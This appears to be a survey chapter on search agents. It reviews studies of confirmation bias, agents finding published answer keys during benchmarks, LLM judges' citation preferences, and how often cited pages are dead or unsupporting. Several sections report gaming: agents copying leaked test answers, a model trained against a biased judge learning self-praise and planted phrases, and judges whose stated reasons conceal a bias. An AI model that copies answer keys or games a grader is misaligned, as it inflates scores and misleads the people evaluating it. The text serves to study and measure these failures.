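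## Do agents look for evidence or for the answer they expect?

Search agents often have a likely answer in the model's memory before their first query, and they may then look for pages that agree with it rather than pages that could prove it wrong. An agent makes the same mistake when it retrieves two copies of a false document and counts the second as confirmation, even though the second copy adds no new evidence.

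An agent may also look for the answer the grader expects. It may search for a published copy of the answer key, or find one by accident, and repeat what it says. Agents that confirm their own guesses keep whatever errors are in their memory. Copying the key helps an agent do well on the test, but doesn't make it better at answering unpublished questions. An outcome reward could encourage both habits, because any answer that matches the key earns the reward, however the agent got it. But none of the main experiments on these habits compares the same model before and after outcome training, so they don't show whether training caused the behavior.

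### Answering without searching

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses three tests to find out whether agents discover answers or only verify guesses. The first test took away the search tools and gave each model four attempts at every question. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% of the questions from memory and MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5%. With search, their scores rose to 69.8% and 73.0%. Search added 49 points to DeepSeek's score and only 29 to MiniMax's, a difference that isn't visible from their scores with search alone.

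A model that answers correctly from memory may have seen the test, or it may have combined facts that it learned separately. Counting the best of four attempts also rewards lucky guesses. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can find information it hasn't already learned.

The second test used BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents and labels showing which ones support each answer. The experimenters removed the supporting documents, so agents could still search but would find only irrelevant or superficially relevant ones. The average accuracy of six models fell from 26.1% without a search tool to 6.2% with one. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest fall, to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 ended lowest, at 2.3%.

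*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as evidence that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe, a failure it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence. On this reading, the agents looked for support for their guesses, found none and went wrong. But an agent that relied heavily on its memory would have kept its guess and scored about 26%. The agents may instead have relied on memory too little, trusting the superficially relevant pages over their own correct memories.

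The instructions may also explain part of the fall. Models without tools were told to make their best guess when uncertain, while most models with tools were told to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the second prompt might withhold a correct guess, and the published scores don't separate wrong answers from missing ones. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could repeat the no-tools test with the cautious prompt and count how often agents with search wrote down the right answer and then dropped it.

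### Where do the queries come from?

The third test traced the key information in each query to the place where it first appeared. If an agent working on the perfume question reads a passage that names Britney Spears and then searches for her birthplace, the query counts as coming from retrieved evidence. If the agent thought of Spears before reading anything, the query counts as coming from the model. For every model tested, more than half of the queries came from the model, and the share rose above 60% later in the search.

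BrowseComp questions describe a person or thing through obscure clues, and often the only practical way to answer them is to think of a candidate and check it. This method fails if the agent sticks with a bad candidate or overlooks a better one.

Agents also appear to overlook evidence that their own searches return. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used it 25% to 32% of the time. The experimenters counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, so they would have missed later or unstated uses.

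*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model in four agent frameworks on 300 BrowseComp questions. It counted a run as showing confirmation bias if at least half of the queries concerned one wrong candidate, which happened in only 6.7% to 9.7% of runs. In the most accurate framework, however, the agent came across the right answer during its search but did not use it in 30.7% of runs. In the paper's example, the answer is the Kenyan actor Nicholas Munene Mutuma, but the agent kept searching for Filipina actresses even after it found a page about him.

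This example shows that an agent can commit to a wrong idea without settling on one person. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) used a broader measure and traced about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to a poor choice of search direction. The starting belief also matters. When *DeepRewind* (2026) had a GPT-4o research agent start from the least plausible of several competing beliefs, later evidence overturned 46.4% of the conclusions the agent had accepted along the way.

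### Questions about the last 90 days

To keep agents from answering from memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the test was built. One question asks for the title of an eight-minute film made by two companies, one named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. Reviewers discarded any question that a person could solve in half an hour or answer from older pages.

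Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Nine of them scored 27 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not harder to research. Agents also solved fewer of the new questions in a few steps, as one would expect if they had been confirming remembered answers on BrowseComp.

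The number of answers a model remembers doesn't predict its losses very well. MiniMax M2.5 could answer about twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory as the other five models in the document-removal test, but it lost 32 points on the new questions, while those five lost an average of 30. So remembered answers are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Background knowledge may matter more, because a model that recognises the people and places in a question can write better queries even if it doesn't know the answer.

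The results don't show what outcome training contributes. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who observed an agent relying more on memory as it trained with IGPO. After training, a language-model judge classed 29.9% of the agent's answers as driven by retrieved evidence. Even among its correct answers the figure was 59.4%, so about four in ten rested mainly on something else. When they trained with their own reward for using evidence, the figures were 41.9% and 70.2%. But IGPO's extra reward for steps towards the reference answer could itself encourage an agent to think of the right answer early.

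### Planting the wrong idea

An agent's real guesses are hard to study because an experimenter doesn't know where they came from. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) controlled the agents' starting point. They generated 1,000 small invented worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, a question and a known answer, and tested ten models. Because the names and facts were new, the models could not answer from memory.

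The first experiment varied only the order of the search results. For example, one question asked who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. On the first page of results, one document named Ines Ashdown (the right answer), one named Maren Morrow (a wrong answer), and one was unhelpful. Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often when the document containing it came first, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, failed to respond so often that the effect could not be estimated reliably.

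The collection held three documents supporting the right name and two supporting the wrong one, but the first page showed one of each, and the agents could make only three tool calls. With so little evidence, declining to choose was sensible. GLM-5 did so in 89% of its runs, which helps explain why it showed the smallest effect. When Xiao and Yu gave the models all five documents at once, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The models could then see that more documents supported the right name, so the contrast may come from having more evidence as well as from not having to search for it. The amount of evidence may also explain why Zhu and colleagues found that the position of misleading documents hardly affected long research reports, since those agents could search much more.

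In a second experiment, agents started with a record of ten unproductive search steps. Eight of nine models were then less likely to switch to the productive line of search than when they started with ten neutral steps. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after the neutral record but in only 23.5% after the unproductive one. Describing the earlier steps as someone else's work made no detectable difference, so the agents don't seem to have been defending their own work. They may have been continuing the pattern in the record.

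The third experiment planted a wrong hypothesis. In one case the user asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, says they think it was Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The true author is Dagny Vantiel. Three firsthand records from the time support Vantiel, and three later records name Corvane, so an agent that finds both kinds has a good reason to prefer Vantiel.

The hint could lead to a wrong answer at three stages. The agent might never retrieve a document that supports the true answer, it might see one in the results but not open it, or it might open one and still answer wrongly. The table shows how much the hint reduced accuracy, retrieval and opening, in percentage points. The last column shows how often agents that had opened such a document still answered wrongly, without the hint and with it.

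| Model | Accuracy lost | Retrieval lost | Opening lost | Wrong after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% → 0% |

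The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the firsthand records. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved them but often didn't open them. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually opened them but still gave the wrong answer more often than without the hint. Claude Opus 5 lost no accuracy, and neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor Claude Sonnet 5 showed a detectable loss.

The wording of the queries largely explains the retrieval failures. With the hint, 79% of Luna's queries contained the wrong candidate's name, compared with 14% without it. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing "Corvane" brought up documents about Corvane. Luna may have preferred evidence for the hint, or it may just have reused the user's words. A search engine that matches by meaning might have returned more of the opposing records.

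### Does telling an agent to look for counter-evidence help?

Xiao and Yu then tried two instructions on some of the models that had received the wrong hint. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis, and the other was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to accuracy.

| Model | Search for evidence against | Read both sides |
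|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to search for opposing evidence helped the GPT-5.6 models more than the instruction to read both sides, because it made them write different queries. An agent that has found only Corvane's name can follow the instruction to read both sides by opening one document about Corvane. Qwen3-Next opened the true records more often and was more accurate when told to search for opposing evidence, while telling it to read both sides changed little.

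GLM-5 already opened the right documents in nearly every run where it found them. Its accuracy rose by 30 points with hardly any change in what it opened, so the instruction must have changed how it weighed the records or how willing it was to choose. MiniMax M2.5 opened true records more often but became less accurate. It's not clear why, but more reading may not help a model that misjudges the evidence. A developer who measured only whether agents read both sides would have concluded that MiniMax had improved.

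These tests were exploratory, and the planted hypothesis came from the user rather than the agent, so an agent may have followed it out of deference (sycophancy). Xiao and Yu also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching. This caused no detectable loss of accuracy in any model with usable results, and GLM-5 gained 9.5 points. But a model has no reason to believe its guess about an invented book, so this result is weak evidence about guesses that a model bases on years of web text in its training data.

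*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines guesses that models form from evidence, though without a search engine. It adapts a 1960 psychology experiment in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and try to discover the hidden rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" may test 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. If the rule is simply that the numbers increase, 1, 2, 3 would fit too, but only this second test shows that the guess was wrong.

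Models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. The six that reasoned before answering proposed between about one and seven that didn't fit for every ten that did. Encouraging those six to try opposite examples, or asking them to track a second rule covering everything the first excluded, raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56% on average. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on examples of this behaviour, and it carried over to a different puzzle. Some developers go further and train search agents to try to disprove their own candidate answers.

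Testing a case that fits a guess isn't always biased, however, because the test can refute the guess if the true rule is narrower. Similarly, a search for Corvane and the Tannerholt tables might return a page saying that Corvane only translated them. Whether a search is biased depends on whether the query could turn up opposing evidence and whether the agent would accept it.

### Finding the grader's answer

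Some answers are already on the web next to their questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (a different team from the one that studied rubrics), looked for this in runs of Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, on 6,803 medical and scientific questions from six public sets. They distinguish three levels of leakage:

- The search results include an address associated with test material, such as a dataset host or a quiz site.
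- A page the agent opens contains the wording of the question but not the answer.
- A page the agent opens contains both the question and its answer.

They detected the first level by matching web addresses against a list of patterns, and the second by measuring the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question. For the third, they used a language model to check whether the page paired the exact question with the correct answer. In a manual check of one question set, the model found 83% of these cases and had no false positives.

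The table gives the share of questions affected by the first and third levels. It also compares the agent's accuracy on questions where it opened a page containing the answer with its accuracy on all other questions. Both accuracy figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Question set | Suspicious address | Answer on an opened page | Accuracy with the answer | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
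| MedMCQA | 74.5% | 24.3% | 95% | 85% |
| MMLU (medical) | 29.8% | 7.7% | 98% | 95% |
| Medbullets | 31.9% | 3.0% | 8 of 9 right | 76% |
| MedQA | 31.5% | 2.7% | 97% | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 48.3% | 2.0% | 3 of 3 right | 23% |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 0.9% | 74% | 40% |

The agent made good use of the answers it found. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a published answer and 79% of the time one step later. Some sites list the options in a different order, which could mislead the agent at first, but it often corrected itself within a step or two.

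The first level is much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues treat a suspicious address as a sign that the agent was looking for test material, but their list includes all of GitHub and any address containing a word such as "question" or "test". An agent that pastes part of an exam question into a search engine will get exam sites without looking for them. On two of the six sets, accuracy was lower when these suspicious addresses appeared.

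They estimate that this inflated scores by up to 4% on the part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The figure seems to come from comparing the full score, 24.8%, with the 20.8% on questions that produced no suspicious address. But the agent opened a page with the answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, so without those pages its score would have fallen by at most 2 points. The questions with and without suspicious addresses probably also differed in difficulty. On MedMCQA, where leaked answers were common, leaving out the affected questions lowered the score by a little over two points.

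Commercial agents find published answers too. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so the pages can't have added much to its score. Valyu, an agent that searches more specialised sources, visited no such pages for those questions. But it found leaked material for at least 65 of 100 questions drawn from PubMed, a database of medical papers that it searches. Searching a more selective collection therefore doesn't prevent leakage if the test questions come from it.

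Developers have reported similar cases. Anthropic revised the BrowseComp scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection method found more "unintended solutions", in which leaked material had helped the model. The best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a separate test with several agents working together, the model still solved 8 of 11 flagged problems when Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran them again. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered the single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%, and the model still solved 5 of 11 flagged problems on the second run.

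The effect on these scores is small, but it could be larger in training, where the same question set may come up repeatedly and every copied answer earns a reward. Wang and colleagues also tested the model that Tongyi Deep Research was built on, but only for accuracy, so their results don't show whether training made the agent more likely to look for published answers.

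## What kinds of citation do graders reward?

Citations don't affect the score when an answer is checked against an answer key, but a person or an LLM judge grading a whole report sees them. Any feature of the citations that the grader likes raises the score, and training can then make that feature more common. Because of this incentive, WebGPT warns about references chosen to convince the people rating them.

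A search agent would learn to cite pages that support its claims if graders opened those pages and checked, but it would learn to pad its reference list if they rewarded the number of references.

### What the public votes for

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a public website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous search models and vote for the better answer. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact. Many of the others asked for things like recommendations or analysis, which can't be graded against an answer key.

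They then estimated which features of an answer went with winning, using a Bradley–Terry model:

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = s_A − s_B + β·d

s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, d is the normalised difference between their answers in some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so if two models are equally strong and their answers differ by one unit of d, the answer with more citations wins about 55% of the time. For length, β was 0.334, so the longer answer wins about 58% of the time under the same conditions.

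Part of the citation effect may be a length effect, since longer answers have room for more citations and the two coefficients seem to come from separate regressions. The citation effect was largest for questions that asked for analysis, and Miroyan and colleagues did not detect it for requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

They also sorted the cited websites into types and held the number of citations constant. Voters tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (β = 0.073), community sites and blogs such as Reddit and Substack (0.061), and social media (0.057). Answers that cited Wikipedia or related sites, a category that includes wikiHow, were less likely to win (−0.071). These effects are small, since for evenly matched models one unit of d moves the chance of winning from 50% to between 48% and 52%.

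This is roughly the reverse of the ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*, where language models put social media users near the bottom. But voters may have cared about relevance and freshness, which happened to differ between types of site, so their votes don't show that they think TikTok is more reliable than an encyclopedia. When Miroyan and colleagues read losing answers that cited Wikipedia, they found that the articles were often long and only loosely related to the question, or that the question needed recent news. One user who asked about sport, for example, preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's up-to-date sports pages.

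For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues downloaded the cited pages and had a language model split each answer into claims. The model then marked whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win (β = 0.29), but the most worrying result is that answers with more irrelevant citations were too (β = 0.27). The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

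These figures are correlations, and an answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of every kind. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were also close to the subject, and the answer inferred only slightly more than the page stated, so a voter could reasonably find them useful. If the figures did describe causes, a citation would help an answer almost as much when it didn't support the claim as when it did. Irrelevant citations are also easier to produce, because the agent doesn't have to find the right page.

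### What researchers prefer

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for the number of citations. They analysed two existing datasets in which experts had compared pairs of answers, with citations, to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons, made by 102 researchers. ResearchQA has only 169, made by 31 annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them. In both, the raters could open the cited sources.

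Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

D = −Σ p_i·log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites one paper four times has the same number of citations but a diversity of 0. For ResearchQA they also counted mismatches, such as a number in the text with no entry in the reference list. Their regressions controlled for length and for how much content appeared in only one of the two answers.

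They then gave the same pairs to four openly available LLM judges: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork. Skywork's developers had trained it specifically to compare answers. The judges received only the text and could not open the sources. The table shows, for each feature, how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over the other answer grew by one standard deviation.

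| Feature | Experts, SciArena | LLM judges, SciArena | Experts, ResearchQA | LLM judges, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | Llama +7.8, Gemma +8.8, others not significant |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | Skywork −12.8, Llama −2.1, others not significant | −6.5 | No significant effect |
| Mismatched citations | Not measured | Not measured | −10.1 | No significant effect |

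The experts preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but had fewer citations overall, and they penalised broken references. On ResearchQA, the LLM judges reacted less than the experts to both the number of citations and broken references. On SciArena, however, the LLM judge Skywork penalised long lists of citations far more than the experts did. An agent trained with Skywork as its judge might learn to cite sparingly, while one trained with Gemma might learn nothing about how many citations to include.

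### Why do the two studies disagree?

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Miroyan and colleagues did not separate the number of citations from their diversity. An answer that cites eight different pages has more citations, and more diverse ones, than an answer that cites four. Hou and colleagues' experts favored greater diversity but marked answers down for a greater number. Roughly, an answer one standard deviation higher on both measures would gain about 5 points on ResearchQA and lose about 2 on SciArena. The experts clearly disliked extra citations only when they added no variety.

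Citation counts may also reflect how much research a model did in Search Arena, where each model did its own searching. They didn't in SciArena, because both models wrote from the same retrieved documents. In Search Arena, one of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons when its developers let it take in more search results, and 57.6% with the usual amount. Members of the public who voted for answers with more citations may therefore have been voting partly for better research.

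Another possible reason is that experts check citations more often. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but trusted them less when they had checked the citations. This fits the idea that citations impress people who don't open them. However, people who already doubt an answer are probably more likely to check it, so checking may not have caused the lower trust. SciArena's researchers also had access to the sources but may not have opened them.

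Expertise could affect how graders judge citations even if they don't open the links. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know that it has nothing to do with the claim, while someone choosing a laptop can't judge a page from its address. These explanations could all be true. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give the same answers to experts and the public and record which links they opened.

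### Can a judge tell a good reference from a bad one?

Hou and colleagues also took one answer from each pair in ResearchQA and damaged its references without changing its text. They moved every publication year into the future, replaced each year with a wrong one from the past, shuffled the words of each title, or swapped the web addresses among the references.

Wrong years or shuffled titles made all four LLM judges less likely to choose an answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the addresses lowered the rate by only 2 to 4 points, which was significant for only two judges. But swapped addresses are arguably the worst of these errors for a reader, because every link then leads to the wrong page. A judge that can't open links is unlikely to notice the swap unless an address contains words from the title.

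The judges also penalized wrong years in the past more than years in the future, although a paper from the future is impossible. Judges checking whether the references were valid would be expected to do the reverse. These judges may have treated the older dates as a sign of outdated research, though none of them showed a significant preference for newer citations on SciArena.

LLM judges have responded to dates in other tests. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two judges pairs of answers from the Reddit forum that had supplied most of WebGPT's questions, and added invented labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer in a pair 72% of the time when it was labelled as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. It also preferred answers labelled as written by an expert. The judges' written reasons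 never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same pattern in a test with six judges, which rarely acknowledged the labels.

The labels described who had written the answer and when, not the sources it cited. But the experiments suggest that anyone who audits a judge by reading its explanations could miss a bias towards certain sources. A judge could favour answers that cite famous publishers and still say it chose them for their clarity and completeness.

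### Do invented references fool LLM judges?

A judge has authority bias if it gives an answer credit for citing an authority, whether or not the authority supports the answer. Experiments from 2024 found conflicting results, and they used judges that developers have since replaced.

In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues listed authority bias among twelve biases of LLM judges. They had a model add an invented citation, such as one to a nonexistent textbook, to one of two answers and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. Because verdicts sometimes change anyway, they also repeated the comparison with nothing added. The table shows four of the six judges.

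| Judge | Same verdict when repeated unchanged | Same verdict with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

The invented citation changed many of ChatGPT's verdicts and almost none of GPT-4-Turbo's. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books or quotations. These results count any change of verdict, so by themselves they don't show that the citation helped the answer. But in the cases Ye and colleagues describe, the judge's stated reasons for its choice included the citation.

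Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried and failed to use this bias to raise a model's score. They first added real references on the general subject to the end of each answer. In a second version, they chose five to seven references to match what GPT-4 had written on the same question and spread them through the answer, as in an essay. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, lowered the model's score by 49% in the first version and 48% in the second, and often called the citations "unnecessary".

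The two results are compatible. Ye and colleagues added a single citation to a statement, where it could look natural. Feuer and colleagues added several citations to answers on subjects such as programming, where people rarely expect a bibliography, and the judge's instructions called for concise answers. The failure of these citations also doesn't show that the judge gave much weight to truth. In a separate test with the same judge, changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by only 13%, while a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

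The more recent *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested a related question, how citations affect a model's own answers. Seven models were given true and false claims, some with real citations and some with invented ones. Adding either kind of citation raised the rate of hallucinations, while the prestige of the journal or conference made almost no difference. If judges behave the same way, an agent would gain more by attaching some citation to every claim than by finding prestigious sources. But weighing a claim is a different task from comparing two reports, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* gives no sign that current judges simply prefer more citations.

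### From a judge's taste to a trained habit

A judge's taste matters for training only if the model finds it and the reward makes the behaviour more common. In the experiment with deliberately biased judges described earlier, Wang and colleagues write the score that judge J gives to answer y as

J(y) = r_true(y) + B(y) + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random error. The paper defines reward hacking as training in which B rises on average while r_true stays level or falls.

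So a grader's preference for citations is only sometimes a bias. A citation that supports its claim makes the answer better, so the credit for it belongs in r_true, while credit for an irrelevant citation belongs in B. A judge that can't open the cited page can't tell the two apart and will tend to reward both equally.

With an ordinary judge, r_true and B are impossible to observe separately. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded the ordinary judge's score separately from the bonus they had added, which was 0.5 whenever an answer had the chosen feature. They tested four features on two sets of tasks, one of medical questions and one of detailed instructions:

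- The model learned to use particular words and to praise its own answer on both sets.
- It learned to add phrases of blessing only on the medical questions.
- It learned to use a particular layout only on the instructions.

Citations were not among the features. The damage was sometimes large. On a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training. Training with the ordinary judge raised its score to 47.4, but training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The model also learned to exploit two other biases on medical questions. It still improved when trained with those, though by less than with the ordinary judge. A bias can therefore reduce the gain from training without making the model worse than it was at the start, which would be harder to notice.

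Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language-model agent could find when hacking began. It could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores from the training logs, but not the separate parts of the score. By comparing early answers with late ones, it detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimates of when it began were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step on its own each missed three of the six runs. A gradual rise in citations to one publisher would be similarly hard to spot in a single answer, since each citation could look reasonable.

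Models also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and scientific tasks in which weak judges reported gains that a panel of stronger models did not confirm. Stronger judges reduced the problem, but training still made answers more complete and better at meeting criteria that require something to be present, while making them less factually correct, relevant and concise. "Cites sources for its main claims" is one such criterion, and an agent can meet it with poor sources as easily as with good ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits LLM judges of mathematics, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) is about predicting, before training, which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit.

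### Have search agents learned to serve these tastes?

There is evidence that graders favor certain citations, but these experiments don't show that search agents learn to supply them. None of them trained a search agent on a grader with known citation preferences and then measured what it cited. Miroyan, Hou and their colleagues studied finished answers. Wang and colleagues trained a model, but it didn't search, and the features it exploited had nothing to do with sources.

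Citations seem easy to exploit. A model can learn to exploit only what it sometimes produces, and agents that write reports already cite sources in almost every answer, so training would have plenty of examples to reinforce. Voters' preferences could also shape training directly, since Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their votes to train reward models. A reward model trained on those votes might reward irrelevant citations, while one trained on the researchers' votes in SciArena might favour fewer citations from more varied sources.

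Miroyan and colleagues compared two Perplexity models that use the same search system, one of which reasons before answering. The reasoning model cited more community sites and blogs and fewer Wikipedia articles, as voters in their study preferred, but it also cited fewer sources overall, which voters did not prefer. It may simply have been better at discarding irrelevant pages. Without details of how Perplexity trained the two models, nobody outside the company can tell whether user votes contributed to the difference.

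## How often do cited pages support what agents say?

Several research teams have compared agents' sentences with the pages they cite, usually using software and an LLM judge. Their results vary widely, partly because the teams tested different agents and counted different things.

### Four tests of a citation

A citation can fail because its address doesn't exist, the page doesn't open, the page is off topic, or the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Suppose an agent's report on Britney Spears's childhood has 100 citations. The numbers below are invented but fall within the ranges researchers have found for real systems.

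| Test | Example of a failure | Fail | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address exists | A plausible address on a newspaper's website where there was never a page | 4 | 96 |
| The page opens | A fan site that has closed | 6 | 90 |
| The page is on the topic | A history of McComb's railway | 7 | 83 |
| The page supports the sentence | A biography that never mentions her school, cited for the school's name | 28 | 55 |

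A researcher could fairly score this report at 55%. Excluding pages that don't open would raise the score to 61% (55 of 90), and also excluding pages on other topics would raise it to 66% (55 of 83). These scores don't cover sentences without citations.

A citation can also pass all four tests but still lead to an unreliable page. Suppose 12 of the remaining 55 citations lead to the famous magazine that gets a third of its dates and places wrong. All 12 pages support their sentences, but about four of those sentences are false. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to the reliability of the source.

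Checking whether a claim is true takes more work than comparing it with one page. In *DeepFact* (2026), a system built to check claims in research reports judged 83.4% of them correctly, and human experts reached 90.9% only after several rounds of auditing.

### Invented and dead addresses

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) applied the first two tests to about 23,000 addresses in reports that ten systems had written for *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks. When an address returned an error, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had existed and gone offline, and they counted any address without one as invented. The table shows five of the systems.

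| System | Addresses per task | Invented | Once existed | All dead links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5.9% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of the web addresses they cite than models with ordinary search do, 10.7% against 4.8%. But Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the deep research addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the average for ordinary search, so the difference comes from Gemini.

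Whether a dead link ever worked may be more informative. One that once worked suggests that the system found the page through an outdated search index. GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models cited no such links, so all their dead links counted as invented. This is consistent with the models sometimes writing addresses from memory, though each supplied only 300 to 400.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, which uses a similar check, calls addresses with no archived copy likely inventions.

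In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from a set of 2,177 written by experts in 32 fields, and 8.2% of their links were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The differences between fields were larger for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where readers may most need to check sources.

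Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests an address and looks for an archived copy, and let them correct their answers to 435 of the questions. The share of dead links in the answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10–20% of addresses, but in a sample of these, most were live pages or pages that blocked automated visitors.

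A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead. The tool doesn't help with the other two tests. An agent could replace an invented address with a link to a working page that doesn't support the sentence, and the experiment didn't measure how often this happened.

### The standard measure of support

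Researchers most often measure support with a method from *DeepResearch Bench* called FACT. An LLM judge extracts each statement and the address cited for it. If several statements with the same address give the same fact, it keeps only one. Software then downloads the page, and the judge decides whether the text supports the statement. For task t, the accuracy is

Acc_t = N_s,t / N_u,t

where N_u,t is the number of different statement–address pairs and N_s,t is the number that the judge accepts. A report with no citations gets 0. Citation accuracy is the average of Acc_t over all tasks. FACT also gives the average number of supported pairs per report.

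Du and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. At those rates, a system whose true accuracy was 50% would score 52%, so the judge's mistakes should not distort the results much.

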